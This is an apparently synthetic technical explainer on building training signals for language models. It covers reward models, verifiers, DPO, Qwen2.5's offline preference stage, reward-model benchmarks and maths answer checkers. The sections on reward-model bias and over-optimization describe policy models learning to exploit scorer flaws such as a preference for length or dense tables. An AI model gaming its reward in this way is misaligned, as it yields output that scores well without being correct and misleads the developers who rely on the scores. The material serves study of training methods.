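# Constructing reliable training signals for skills that reward models evaluate poorly

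## Reward models, verifiers and prepared training data

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers build it in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to continue text from the web, books and code. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant and try to improve particular skills, such as solving mathematics problems or getting facts right. In many post-training methods, the model produces answers, a person or a program judges them, and the training algorithm makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. The model being trained is called the policy model, and the information that determines which answers the algorithm favours is called the training signal.

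For many qualities, the training signal comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human or automated preferences to score answers. Reward models score tone and helpfulness fairly well, but they are less reliable on whether a long derivation is valid or a date is correct, so developers often check such answers by other means before training starts. They sample answers, compare them with stored solutions, run the code or look up the evidence, and then train on the accepted and rejected answers.

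### Imitation, then preferences

A pretrained model has not learned to answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with more quiz questions, an example from Lambert (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to answer. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token. The loss (the number that training reduces) is the same as in pretraining, except that it excludes the prompt's tokens, so the model learns to write answers and not questions. The model imitates the answers it is shown, including any mistakes, and sees no examples of answers to avoid.

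*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI added human preferences to the training of its InstructGPT models. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations and trained a reward model on human comparisons of answers. They then used a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), to train the fine-tuned model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

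The usual reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry formula for paired comparisons. Take a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, and let $r(x,y)$ be the score of an answer. The probability that a judge prefers the first answer is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three gives 0.95. Only the difference counts: adding ten to both scores changes nothing, so a score on its own has no fixed meaning, and certainly not "true" or "false".

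To build the scorer, developers take a language model and add a small output layer that turns its internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. They train it on pairs in which a judge chose $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$, with the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$. The loss is near zero when the chosen answer scores much higher than the rejected one, and it grows when the rejected answer scores higher.

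A reward model's score is whatever quantity best predicts the judges' choices, and its definition doesn't include truth. If judges tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a reward model that fits their choices perfectly will score the wrong answer higher.

### Verifiers

A verifier accepts or rejects an answer by checking it. In Lambert's mathematics example, the model must find the sum of all primes below 20. It writes its working and puts the result in a marked box, and a short program extracts the result and compares it with the reference answer, 77. In his programming example, the model must write a function that returns Fibonacci numbers. The verifier runs the code on the inputs 0, 1 and 10 and checks that it returns 0, 1 and 55. Many different functions would pass, so there is no single reference answer. For this reason, Lambert and his co-workers dropped the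 term "ground truth" from their first name for the method and called it "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". A verifier can also be a language model that compares an answer with the reference, which helps when the two may differ in wording.

Even matching numbers takes care. A correct answer may be written as 2/4, 1/2 or 0.5, and a verifier that compares characters will reject two of the three. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a toolkit that recognises equivalent forms, and dropped problems that ask for a proof because answer matching is a poor way to check one. A correct answer that the verifier rejects is a false negative, and a wrong answer that it accepts is a false positive. If two slips in adding the primes cancel out, the final answer is right but the reasoning is wrong. Whether accepting that response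 counts as a false positive depends on whether the developer wants to train correct answers or correct reasoning.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares rule-based verifiers with learned reward models. Rule-based verifiers give clear verdicts without the cost and noise of human raters, but they need problems with available reference answers, and many check only the final answer. A learned reward model can score individual steps and questions that have no reference answer. Developers who want a general-purpose assistant therefore usually use both.

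### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A developer can turn verdicts on single answers into training data by pairing the answers. A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Lanchantin and colleagues sampled several answers to each mathematics problem, then drew the chosen one at random from those that passed the verifier and the rejected one at random from those that failed. If the share of answers that pass (the pass rate) is 0 or 100 per cent, the problem yields no pair. In their training, this removed roughly half of the mathematics samples in each batch.

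Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual goal of reinforcement learning with a reward model: get a high average reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model that training began with. A constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. That problem has an exact solution. The best policy $\pi^*$ takes the starting model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by an exponential of the reward:

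$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To compute it, one would have to sum over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But the equation also works in reverse. Solve it for the reward, and

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

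The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. What is left is a loss that contains nothing but the probabilities of two language models. It compares two shifts. The shift of an answer is the change in the logarithm of its probability since training began:

$$\Delta_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

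The loss is small when the chosen answer has shifted upwards relative to the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(x,y_c) - \Delta_\theta(x,y_r)]\big)\Big].$$

- $D$ is the dataset of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over it.
- $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy model, with its current parameters $\theta$, writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$.
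- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this training. (It has nothing to do with the reference answer.)
- $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss holds the policy model to the reference model. A larger value means less drift.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function from above.

At the start of training the two models are identical, so both shifts are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls only to 0.63 with $\beta = 0.1$. Real shifts are larger, because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each of 300 tokens becomes 1 per cent more likely, the whole answer becomes about twenty times more likely.

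Rafailov and colleagues also worked out how strongly each pair affects the model's training. Each pair has a weight between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 when the model ranks the two answers in the opposite order to the label and close to 0 when it clearly ranks them as labeled. This weighting is efficient when the labels are correct, but it doesn't distinguish a hard pair from a mislabeled one. As the model learns from the clean pairs to rank correct answers higher, its ranking disagrees more with the label on a swapped pair, and that pair's weight goes up.

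### Offline and online training

Training is offline when developers sample and label all the answers before it starts. It is online when the current model writes the answers and the judge scores them during training. Lanchantin and colleagues treat the difference as a matter of degree, set by how many updates pass before the model that writes the answers receives the latest parameters. Training is fully online if that happens after every update and offline if it never happens, with values such as 10 or 100 in between. A related term, on-policy, describes answers that the model under training is itself likely to produce. Offline data can be close to on-policy at first if the starting model wrote it, but it becomes less so as the model changes.

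The common online method in this field is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a variant of PPO that needs less memory. For each prompt, it samples a group of answers from the current model and subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. It then makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

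Offline training uses less computing time and is easier to inspect, because the whole dataset exists before training starts, but it usually improves the model less. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, Lanchantin and colleagues raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 47.4 to 53.7 per cent with offline DPO, and to about 58 per cent with online DPO or GRPO. Lambert also finds in the wider literature that online methods do better, but he considers DPO only slightly worse and recommends that most practitioners start with it.

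Since early 2025, when DeepSeek published its R1 model, developers of reasoning models have put most of their effort into long online training runs against verifiers. They still have to collect the problems, reference answers and tests in advance. Lambert lists many developers who also sample answers to every problem before the run begins and keep only the problems of medium difficulty. The verifier labels answers during the run, later than in offline training, but the quality of its labels still depends on what the developer prepared.

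### The two stages of Qwen2.5

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team trained a family of language models that includes seven with downloadable weights, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning on more than a million examples, the team trained the models offline with DPO and then online with GRPO. It used the offline stage for abilities that are hard for a reward model to evaluate, naming reasoning, factuality and instruction following. The team wrote that careful construction and validation of the data made the training signals "both learnable and reliable".

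Most of the checking tools already existed. For the fine-tuning data, the team had run code snippets against unit tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment for executing programs. For instructions with checkable demands, language models had written both the instruction and a program to verify it, and further tests checked the program. For mathematics, the team had used annotated answers and a reward model to select step-by-step solutions.

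The offline stage put this pipeline to work on new queries:

1. The fine-tuned model wrote fresh answers to them.
2. Execution feedback (run the code and see what happens) and answer matching sorted the answers. Those that passed became positive examples, and those that failed became negative ones.
3. Human reviewers and automated checks went over the material again.
4. About 150,000 pairs remained, and the model trained on them with DPO for one epoch, that is, a single pass through the data.

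The model wrote its own answers, so the pairs were on-policy when training began, which is a strength of the design. Training for a single pass at a very low learning rate ($7 \times 10^{-7}$) also limits how much any one bad pair can change the model.

In the online stage, a reward model scored the answers. The team labelled the reward model's training data by six criteria: truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, harmlessness and absence of bias. The answers in this data came from Qwen models at various points of training, and both people and automated processes labelled them. GRPO then sampled eight answers per query and processed first the queries on which the reward model's scores varied most. The team also added the DPO pairs from the offline stage to the reward model's training data, so a wrong label that survived review could harm both the policy model and the reward model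 that later scored it.

The overview names factuality as a target of the offline stage, but the detailed section covers only mathematics, coding, instruction following and logical reasoning. The methods it describes would be of limited use for factuality anyway. Answer matching can handle questions such as "In which year did the Berlin Wall fall?", and the 150,000 pairs may include some of that kind, but it cannot handle a one-page biography in which 36 of 40 checkable claims are right. For that, a developer needs a measure such as factual precision, the share of an answer's checkable claims that the evidence supports (here 90 per cent), and a rule for using it to select a chosen and a rejected answer, but the team describes neither.

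Truthfulness is the first criterion for labelling the reward model's data in the online stage, so a reward model is used to judge factuality, which the overview lists among the skills that are hard for reward models to judge. By factuality, the overview may mean knowledge of the world, whereas the criterion partly concerns faithfulness to the context and data in the prompt, which a judge can check by reading the prompt. But the criterion also demands factual accuracy in general, and the team does not separate the two. The team documents a procedure that supports its claim of reliable signals for reasoning, but it offers no such support for factuality.

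For the reasoning procedure, the team also doesn't report the error rate of the checks, the number of answers per query, the breakdown of the pairs by subject, or the share of labels that the reviewers overturned. Its description of the stage includes no figure for what the stage added to the final model.

### Learnable and reliable

A training signal is reliable when its labels are correct often enough, and their errors harmless enough, to improve the intended skill. It is learnable when the chosen loss can use it to change this particular model in the intended way. Learnability depends heavily on the model. For example, a set of problems can improve a small model considerably but do nothing for a large one that already solves them all.

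With Olympiad problems that have certified answers, a signal can be reliable without being learnable. If the model fails all sixteen attempts at a problem, all sixteen labels are correct, but there is no correct answer to pair with a wrong one. The developer could take the chosen answer from a textbook. The pair's labels would then be perfect, but the model would hardly ever write the chosen text, and making it somewhat more likely may not change the model's actual answers. In *Aligning Large Language Models via Self-Steering Optimization*, which the Qwen team cites for its claim, Xiang, Yu and colleagues (2024) describe one of their datasets as high in accuracy but relatively weak on the on-policy side.

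The opposite case worries methodical developers more because the training curves do not reveal it. Suppose an automated judge favours longer answers, a bias that Lambert reports for GPT-4. The model's sampled answers vary in length, so there are plenty of on-policy pairs. The loss falls smoothly, and the model learns to write longer answers. A low DPO loss shows only that the model fits the labels, so developers have to check separately whether the labels are correct.

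The share of errors in verified training data also depends on how often the model is right, not only on the verifier's accuracy. Suppose a verifier accepts 95 per cent of correct answers and rejects 95 per cent of wrong ones, and a model gets 20 per cent of a hard problem set right. Out of 1,000 sampled answers, the verifier accepts 190 of the 200 correct ones and 40 of the 800 wrong ones. About 17 per cent of the accepted answers are therefore wrong, and any of them can end up as the chosen answer in a preference pair. On an easy set that the model gets 80 per cent right, only about 1 per cent of the accepted answers are wrong, but about 17 per cent of the rejected ones are correct. As the model improves, fewer of the errors are wrong answers that were accepted and more are correct answers that were rejected.

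These dependencies determine the order in which developers prepare training data. A developer first finds out which judgements the reward model gets wrong, since those are the ones worth preparing in advance, and then looks for a better check on reasoning, such as a stored answer, a test suite or a verdict on each step. The developer next chooses which sampled answers to keep and which loss to use, which determines what the model learns from correct and incorrect answers. For factual claims, the developer uses evidence instead of a reference answer and has to turn scores for many small claims into one preference between two answers. The developer then audits the finished dataset, estimates how much of the remaining error training can tolerate, and trains the model. Only the trained model's results on the intended skill can show whether the signals were learnable and reliable.

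## Where reward models misjudge reasoning and facts

The Qwen team designed its offline stage on the premise that reward models have trouble evaluating reasoning and factuality, and published tests from 2024 support this. By 2026, language models that reason before they judge could tell correct from incorrect mathematics quite well, but they had improved much less at judging facts.

To test a reward model, researchers collect several answers to a prompt, establish by other means which one is best, and count how often the model picks it. The model may be a scalar reward model, which takes one answer and returns a number, or a judge, which is a language model instructed to compare or grade answers and write out its verdict.

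### RM-Bench in 2024

Early benchmarks often paired a strong model's answer with a weak model's, so a reward model could pick the better answer by recognising the strong model's style. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) instead took both answers from GPT-4o. For 529 mathematics problems and 228 programming tasks, they sampled repeatedly and used reference answers or unit tests to find one correct and one incorrect answer. For 129 chat prompts, they got the model to insert factual errors into a good answer, and human annotators confirmed the errors. Another 441 prompts test safety.

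GPT-4o then wrote each answer in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing the three correct versions with the three incorrect ones gives nine comparisons per prompt. The styles match in three comparisons. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in three "easy" ones, and the incorrect answer has it in three "hard" ones. Random guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy in each group.

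The best reward model at the time, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, reached 95.7 per cent on safety but only 60.6 on mathematics and 54.5 on code. On the hard comparisons it fell to 28.4 for mathematics and 30.7 for code, which means it scored an elaborately formatted wrong answer above a plainer correct one about seven times in ten. Nvidia's Nemotron-340B-Reward, more than forty times larger, did no better on mathematics (59.8) and only slightly better on code (59.4).

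These averages understate the reward model's ability to recognise a correct solution. An overall score of 60.6 per cent, with 28.4 per cent on the hard comparisons, implies about 77 per cent on the rest. However, a change of layout could override this ability.

### RewardBench 2 in 2025 and 2026

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, made guessing harder. Outside one special domain, each prompt comes with one correct answer and three wrong ones, so chance is 25 per cent. About 70 per cent of the 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. The researchers labelled the answers differently in each domain:

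- Factuality (475 prompts): two language models judged each answer separately, and a label stood only if they agreed. Some of the wrong answers came from models with instructions to make subtle errors.
- Precise instruction following (160): small programs checked constraints such as "Answer without the letter u".
- Mathematics (183): a majority vote among sampled answers proposed the labels, and the researchers then checked every item by hand.
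- Safety (450): GPT-4o applied rubrics on when to comply and when to refuse, and the researchers checked every item.
- Focus (495): a language model altered the prompt slightly to produce off-topic answers. The researchers checked this method and not each item.
- Ties (102): questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow" have several correct answers. A good reward model scores all of them above every wrong one and has no strong favourite among them.

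The factuality labels are the weakest of the six, because an error that both labelling models share becomes part of the answer key.

*Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the highest results of 2026. The researchers used a language model to analyse 100 benchmark cases per domain and write reusable judging instructions, then gave these to the judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On the remaining cases, the judge's average over the five domains other than Ties rose from 68.3 to 86.8 per cent. The table lists this result with four from Malik and colleagues.

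| Model | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar, 2025) | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b (judge, 2025) | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge, 2025) | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge, 2025) | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
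| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with instructions (judge, 2026) | 84.4 | 76.1 | 84.7 | 96.4 | 92.3 | – |

No model is best at every skill. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads on mathematics but trails on factuality. The small Skywork model is nearly perfect on safety and focus but misjudges a third of the precise-instruction cases. The 2026 judge improves on the others only for precise instructions, where 60 test cases remained after the researchers set aside 100. Its factuality score is no higher than Skywork's from the year before.

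Labelling a preference pair only requires comparing two answers, which is easier than picking the correct one out of four. If Skywork picks the correct mathematics answer out of four 77.6 per cent of the time, it ranks that answer above any single wrong one at least as often on average. If the three comparisons were independent, it would do so about 92 per cent of the time, since 0.92 cubed is 0.78. Its error rate on pairs like these would then be between 8 and 22 per cent.

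### Style taken for substance

In one RM-Bench example, a reward model scores three answers about Schrödinger's cat. The first correctly says that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and scores 4.48. The second replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes it wrong, and scores 4.47. The third repeats the error, adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, and scores 4.66. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the model gives the longer wrong answer a 54 per cent chance of being better than the correct one.

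Careful answers are often long and well formatted, so a reward model can use length and formatting to predict which answers people will choose without knowing the subject. One attempted fix is to train the model to score correctness and verbosity separately, as Nemotron-340B-Reward does. Liu, Yao and colleagues plotted its scores and found that the correctness score separated good answers from bad ones only for safety. In mathematics and code, the scores of good and bad answers largely overlapped.

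The bias has since shrunk. *RM-Bench*'s best overall model in 2024 scored 46.6 per cent on hard comparisons across all domains, and a 32-billion-parameter judge in *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) scored 70.7 per cent. That is still well below the score expected of a judge unaffected by style.

### Coherence in place of correctness

A solution can be fluent and well organized but still wrong. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested how much reward models for mathematics rely on the problem. The models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and were trained on correctness labels rather than human preferences. The researchers used best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N solutions to each problem and the reward model picks one. They compared the accuracy of the picks when the reward model was given the solutions with the original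 problem, with no problem, and with a different problem.

A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model was right 64.4 per cent of the time on a single attempt, averaged over four test sets. Using the smallest reward model to choose from 16 solutions raised this to 66.5 per cent, or 66.1 per cent when the problem statement was removed from the reward model's input. The small difference is less striking than it sounds, because selection added only about two points even with the problem statement.

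The effect is clearer with a weaker solver. When a reward model chose among eight solutions from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy rose from 24.8 to 35.2 per cent if the reward model was given the problem, and to 32.2 per cent if it was not. About seven-tenths of the gain therefore came from the solution text alone. When the reward model was given a different problem, accuracy fell to 24.0 per cent, slightly worse than with no selection.

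So these reward models did use the problem, and a mismatch between it and the solution disrupted their scoring. Changing the numbers in the problem also shifted their scores strongly. However, a written solution usually repeats the quantities it needs, so a reward model can get a lot of information from checking whether the text is consistent with itself. That check works well on a weak solver's muddled attempts but is less useful against a strong model's errors, such as a false lemma that the rest of the proof applies consistently.

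### Missing knowledge

An answer's structure does not show whether it gives the right year for a treaty, so a reward model must have learned the date or be able to look it up. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) examined by hand 52 wrong verdicts from judges of long research reports. In four cases (7.7 per cent), the judge had missing or incorrect knowledge and penalised true statements as inventions. In another four, it overlooked missing or fictional references, often because it gave credit for precise-looking numbers. Far more often, in 63.5 per cent of cases, the judge based its verdict on qualities outside the scoring rubric.

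Four of 52 cases is a modest share, but the benchmark is poorly suited to counting factual errors. Its labels come largely from rubrics about coverage, depth and readability, so a report with a wrong date can still be labeled the correct choice.

Malik and colleagues offer indirect evidence that a reward model's competence comes largely from the language model it is built on. They trained reward models from different starting models on the same preference data. For mathematics, the starting model mattered far more than the data. Reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, which is strong at mathematics, beat some built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Yue and colleagues' results suggest the same for facts. Without special instructions, Qwen3-4B scored 48.8 per cent on factuality, Qwen3-8B 52.2 and the much stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash 69.1.

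But the instructions raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's factuality score to 84.4, even though they consisted of procedures and priorities rather than facts. Many of its earlier errors must therefore have had a cause other than missing knowledge. The judge may have encoded the relevant fact but given more weight to something else, or the instructions may have clarified what counts as an error on this particular benchmark.

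### Single errors in long answers

A judge that knows a fact must still notice when an answer gets it wrong. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, adapted the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a small item in a long text. They generated answers to 100 prompts at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They inserted a false statement or a harmful phrase into one copy of an answer, and a similar but correct or harmless one at the same place in the other copy. They made one insertion per 1,000 tokens, which produced 7,200 pairs that differed only in the inserted text.

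The judge model, GPT-4o, detected errors fairly reliably in answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and less reliably in longer ones. It did worst on errors in the middle of an answer. The scalar model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, was less affected by length but did best on errors near the end. Huang and colleagues suspect that this comes from its training, because the texts in a preference pair begin with the same prompt and differ only later. They tested just one model of each kind, so the patterns may not hold for others.

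On the main benchmark, when the task was to pick one of four answers based on retrieved documents, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose correctly 60.4 per cent of the time and the best scalar model 77.5 per cent. The order reversed on the benchmark's pairs of long mathematics solutions, where Gemini reached 90.2 per cent and most scalar models about 70 per cent. The percentages are not comparable across the two tasks because chance is 25 per cent in the first and 50 per cent in the second.

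Missing single errors is especially problematic when scoring factual training data. Two biographies by the same model may differ in only one date out of forty claims. A score for the whole text has to reflect that date despite every difference in wording and arrangement, most of which don't affect accuracy.

### Judges that reason

The premise that reward models judge reasoning and facts poorly may be out of date. A judge that writes out its reasoning can solve a mathematics problem itself and compare its result with the answer it is grading, which a scalar model cannot do in a single pass. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a paper from the Qwen team and two universities, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter judge that scored 95.5 per cent on RM-Bench mathematics and 84.4 on code, compared with 60.6 and 54.5 for the leading scalar model of 2024. Most of the judges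 in these studies are small or more than a year old, so the strongest current models may well do better.

The same judge scored 74.9 on RM-Bench's chat questions, which test factual errors, against 69.5 for the 2024 model. The highest chat score in the team's comparison was 80.4. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists a judge with an even wider gap, JudgeLRM-Qwen3-8B, at 86.4 on mathematics and 54.2 on chat. Reasoning helps most where the judge can derive the answer, which it cannot do for a fact such as a date.

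Two details of these tests can raise judges' scores. RM-Bench takes its mathematics problems from a public collection released in 2021, so the solutions may have been in a judge's pretraining data. Gemini's score of 89.8 on RewardBench 2, which uses mostly new prompts, suggests that this is not the main explanation. Judges also see both answers side by side, whereas a scalar model scores each one alone, and for this reason *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) treats judges' and scalar models' RM-Bench scores as not directly comparable. When Huang and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade each mathematics solution separately, its accuracy fell from 90.2 to 64.9 per cent, partly because it often gave both solutions the same grade and the benchmark counts a tie as an error. Developers can use side-by-side comparison to build preference pairs, but it is harder to use when they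 need a score for every answer in a large group.

A correct verdict can also rest on bad reasons. Wang and colleagues collected human comparisons of answers, used GPT-5 to split the annotators' explanations into separate points, and measured what share of those points a judge also raised. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini picked the better answer about equally often, but o3-mini raised only about half as many of the annotators' points. In one example, the user wanted advertisements within a 100-character limit, and both models correctly preferred the same response. o3 counted characters and found that the other response broke the limit, while o3-mini relied on the preferred response's heading, which described it as under 100 characters.

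Even the best judges recovered only about 40 per cent of the human reasons. Some of the remaining 60 per cent may reflect valid reasons that the annotators did not write down, so it is not an error rate. When Wang and colleagues trained a judge by rewarding only correct verdicts, the share of human reasons it recovered fell from 25 to 21 per cent, and it increasingly praised one answer without comparing it with the other. When they rewarded the reasons too, the share rose to 37 per cent and the verdicts became more accurate.

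The premise that reward models evaluate these skills poorly is now less true of mathematics. A good judge in 2026 is a usable check on ordinary problems, although comparing with a reference answer, where one exists, takes less computation and has errors of its own. For precise instructions, the weakness matters less than the scores suggest, because a short program can check many of them. The premise is most accurate for facts, especially in long answers with many claims. A judge with a search engine can look up missing facts, but it is then a verifier that checks claims against evidence.

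### When training pushes against the score

A reward model's benchmark error rate of 10 or 15 per cent describes its performance on a fixed set of answers. Training against the reward model shifts the answers towards whatever it overrates. This leads to over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising while the quality the developer wanted stalls or declines.

A rare flaw in a reward model can barely affect its benchmark accuracy yet dominate the answers of a model trained hard against it. For example, a reward model might be accurate except that it adds two points to any answer with a dense table of figures, real or invented. If one in a hundred of the starting model's answers contains such a table, only about 2 per cent of random pairs include one, so the flaw can lower benchmark accuracy by at most about two percentage points. Under the best-policy formula behind DPO, however, the two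 extra points multiply the odds of a table by $e^{2/\beta}$, where a smaller $\beta$ permits more drift from the starting model. All else being equal, the share of answers with tables rises from 1 per cent to 7 per cent at $\beta = 1$, 36 per cent at $\beta = 0.5$ and 97 per cent at $\beta = 0.25$.

The reward model's errors also change as the policy model trains. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) explains that the policy model increasingly produces texts unlike any in the reward model's training data, so the reward model has to extrapolate to score them.

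Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, observed such a decline in creative writing. They trained a 32-billion-parameter evaluator on readers' votes for stories and treated its preferences as ground truth. They then trained smaller judges to imitate the evaluator and used them to label data for online DPO. A 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before giving its verdict agreed with the evaluator on 83.2 per cent of a fixed set of pairs. The policy model trained on this judge's verdicts rose to a rating of 803 in the evaluator's comparisons, then fell to 501 by step 460. A policy model trained on the verdicts of an untrained judge of the same size, which was much less accurate on the fixed set, was rated 542 at that step.

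Across eight matched settings, judges that reasoned were more accurate on the fixed pairs, but in seven of them, training with judges that answered directly produced the policy model with the higher peak score. The experiment therefore suggests that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set doesn't guarantee its usefulness in training. It doesn't prove that reasoning harms a training signal, because the two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods. The ground truth was also based on another model's preferences, and a follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive.

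Malik and colleagues found a similar gap between benchmark scores and training results on tasks that include mathematics and factual questions. They first used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, which puts only mild pressure on the score. RewardBench 2 results predicted the outcome well, with a correlation of 0.87. They then ran full PPO training with 17 reward models. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policy models. Some high-scoring reward models barely helped, because they were built on a different base model from the policy model or trained on different prompts.

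Offline training removes one cause of over-optimization. Once the labels are fixed, no reward model scores the policy model's new answers, so the policy model cannot find new flaws in the reward model by trial and error. It can still learn any flaw that the stored labels share, such as a preference for length.

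## Checking reasoning by answers, tests and steps

The labels in an offline dataset are only as reliable as the check that produced them. For reasoning, the final result is easy to check, but the check can be wrong, and flawed reasoning can still lead to a correct result. Checking individual steps helps catch flawed reasoning, but those checks can also be wrong.

### Two error rates

Let $c = 1$ if an answer is correct and $c = 0$ if it is wrong, and let $v = 1$ if the verifier accepts it and $v = 0$ if it does not. The two error rates are

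$$\text{false positive rate} = P(v = 1 \mid c = 0), \qquad \text{false negative rate} = P(v = 0 \mid c = 1).$$

A verifier's false positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false negative rate is the share of correct answers it rejects. Many papers report recall and precision instead. Recall is one minus the false negative rate. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, so it depends on how often the model is right as well as on the verifier.

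In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 mathematics answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, and found that 38.5 per cent were correct. That is a share of the rejections, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all the model's responses. The researchers had sampled four answers to each of more than 250,000 problems, or about a million in all. If nearly all the others were correct and accepted, the 87,000 wrongly rejected answers amount to a false negative rate of roughly 10 per cent, which is still substantial.

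### Matching mathematical answers

Math-Verify, an open-source library from the company Hugging Face, is a widely used checker for mathematics. It takes a model's response and the reference answer, and works in three steps:

1. Extraction: it finds the final answer in the response, usually inside a box that the prompt asked for.
2. Parsing: it turns the typeset formula into a symbolic expression.
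3. Comparison: it tests whether the two expressions are equal, using numerical tolerances and the algebra rules of SymPy, a Python library.

The last two steps are there because a comparison of characters is too strict. In an example from Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, a model answers $1/e^2 - 1/6$ and the reference answer is $(6 - e^2)/(6e^2)$. Over a common denominator the two are identical:

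$$\frac{1}{e^2} - \frac{1}{6} = \frac{6}{6e^2} - \frac{e^2}{6e^2} = \frac{6 - e^2}{6e^2}.$$

A string match rejects a correct answer written in a different form from the reference answer, which is a false negative. A symbolic checker can show that the two are equivalent by subtracting one expression from the other and simplifying the difference to zero.

Each step can fail. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a finding that the extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH, a collection of competition problems, by up to ten points. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that Math-Verify can go wrong on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers, and that parsing a reference answer directly can change the expression. Comparison fails when equality depends on information outside the formulas.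 If the question asks for an angle, 45° and $\pi/4$ are the same answer, but a program can't determine that from the two expressions alone.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how often this happens. They sampled answers to problems from four mathematics training sets and one general-science set, and used GPT-4o to decide which answers agreed with the reference. Its labels closely matched human annotators' labels on 1,000 examples. The table shows the false negative rates, in per cent, of three rule-based checkers on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

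| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl (mostly string matching) | 8 | 14 | 11 | 22 | 65 |
| Qwen-Math | 5 | 6 | 6 | 14 | 42 |
| Math-Verify | 5 | 6 | 5 | 12 | 53 |

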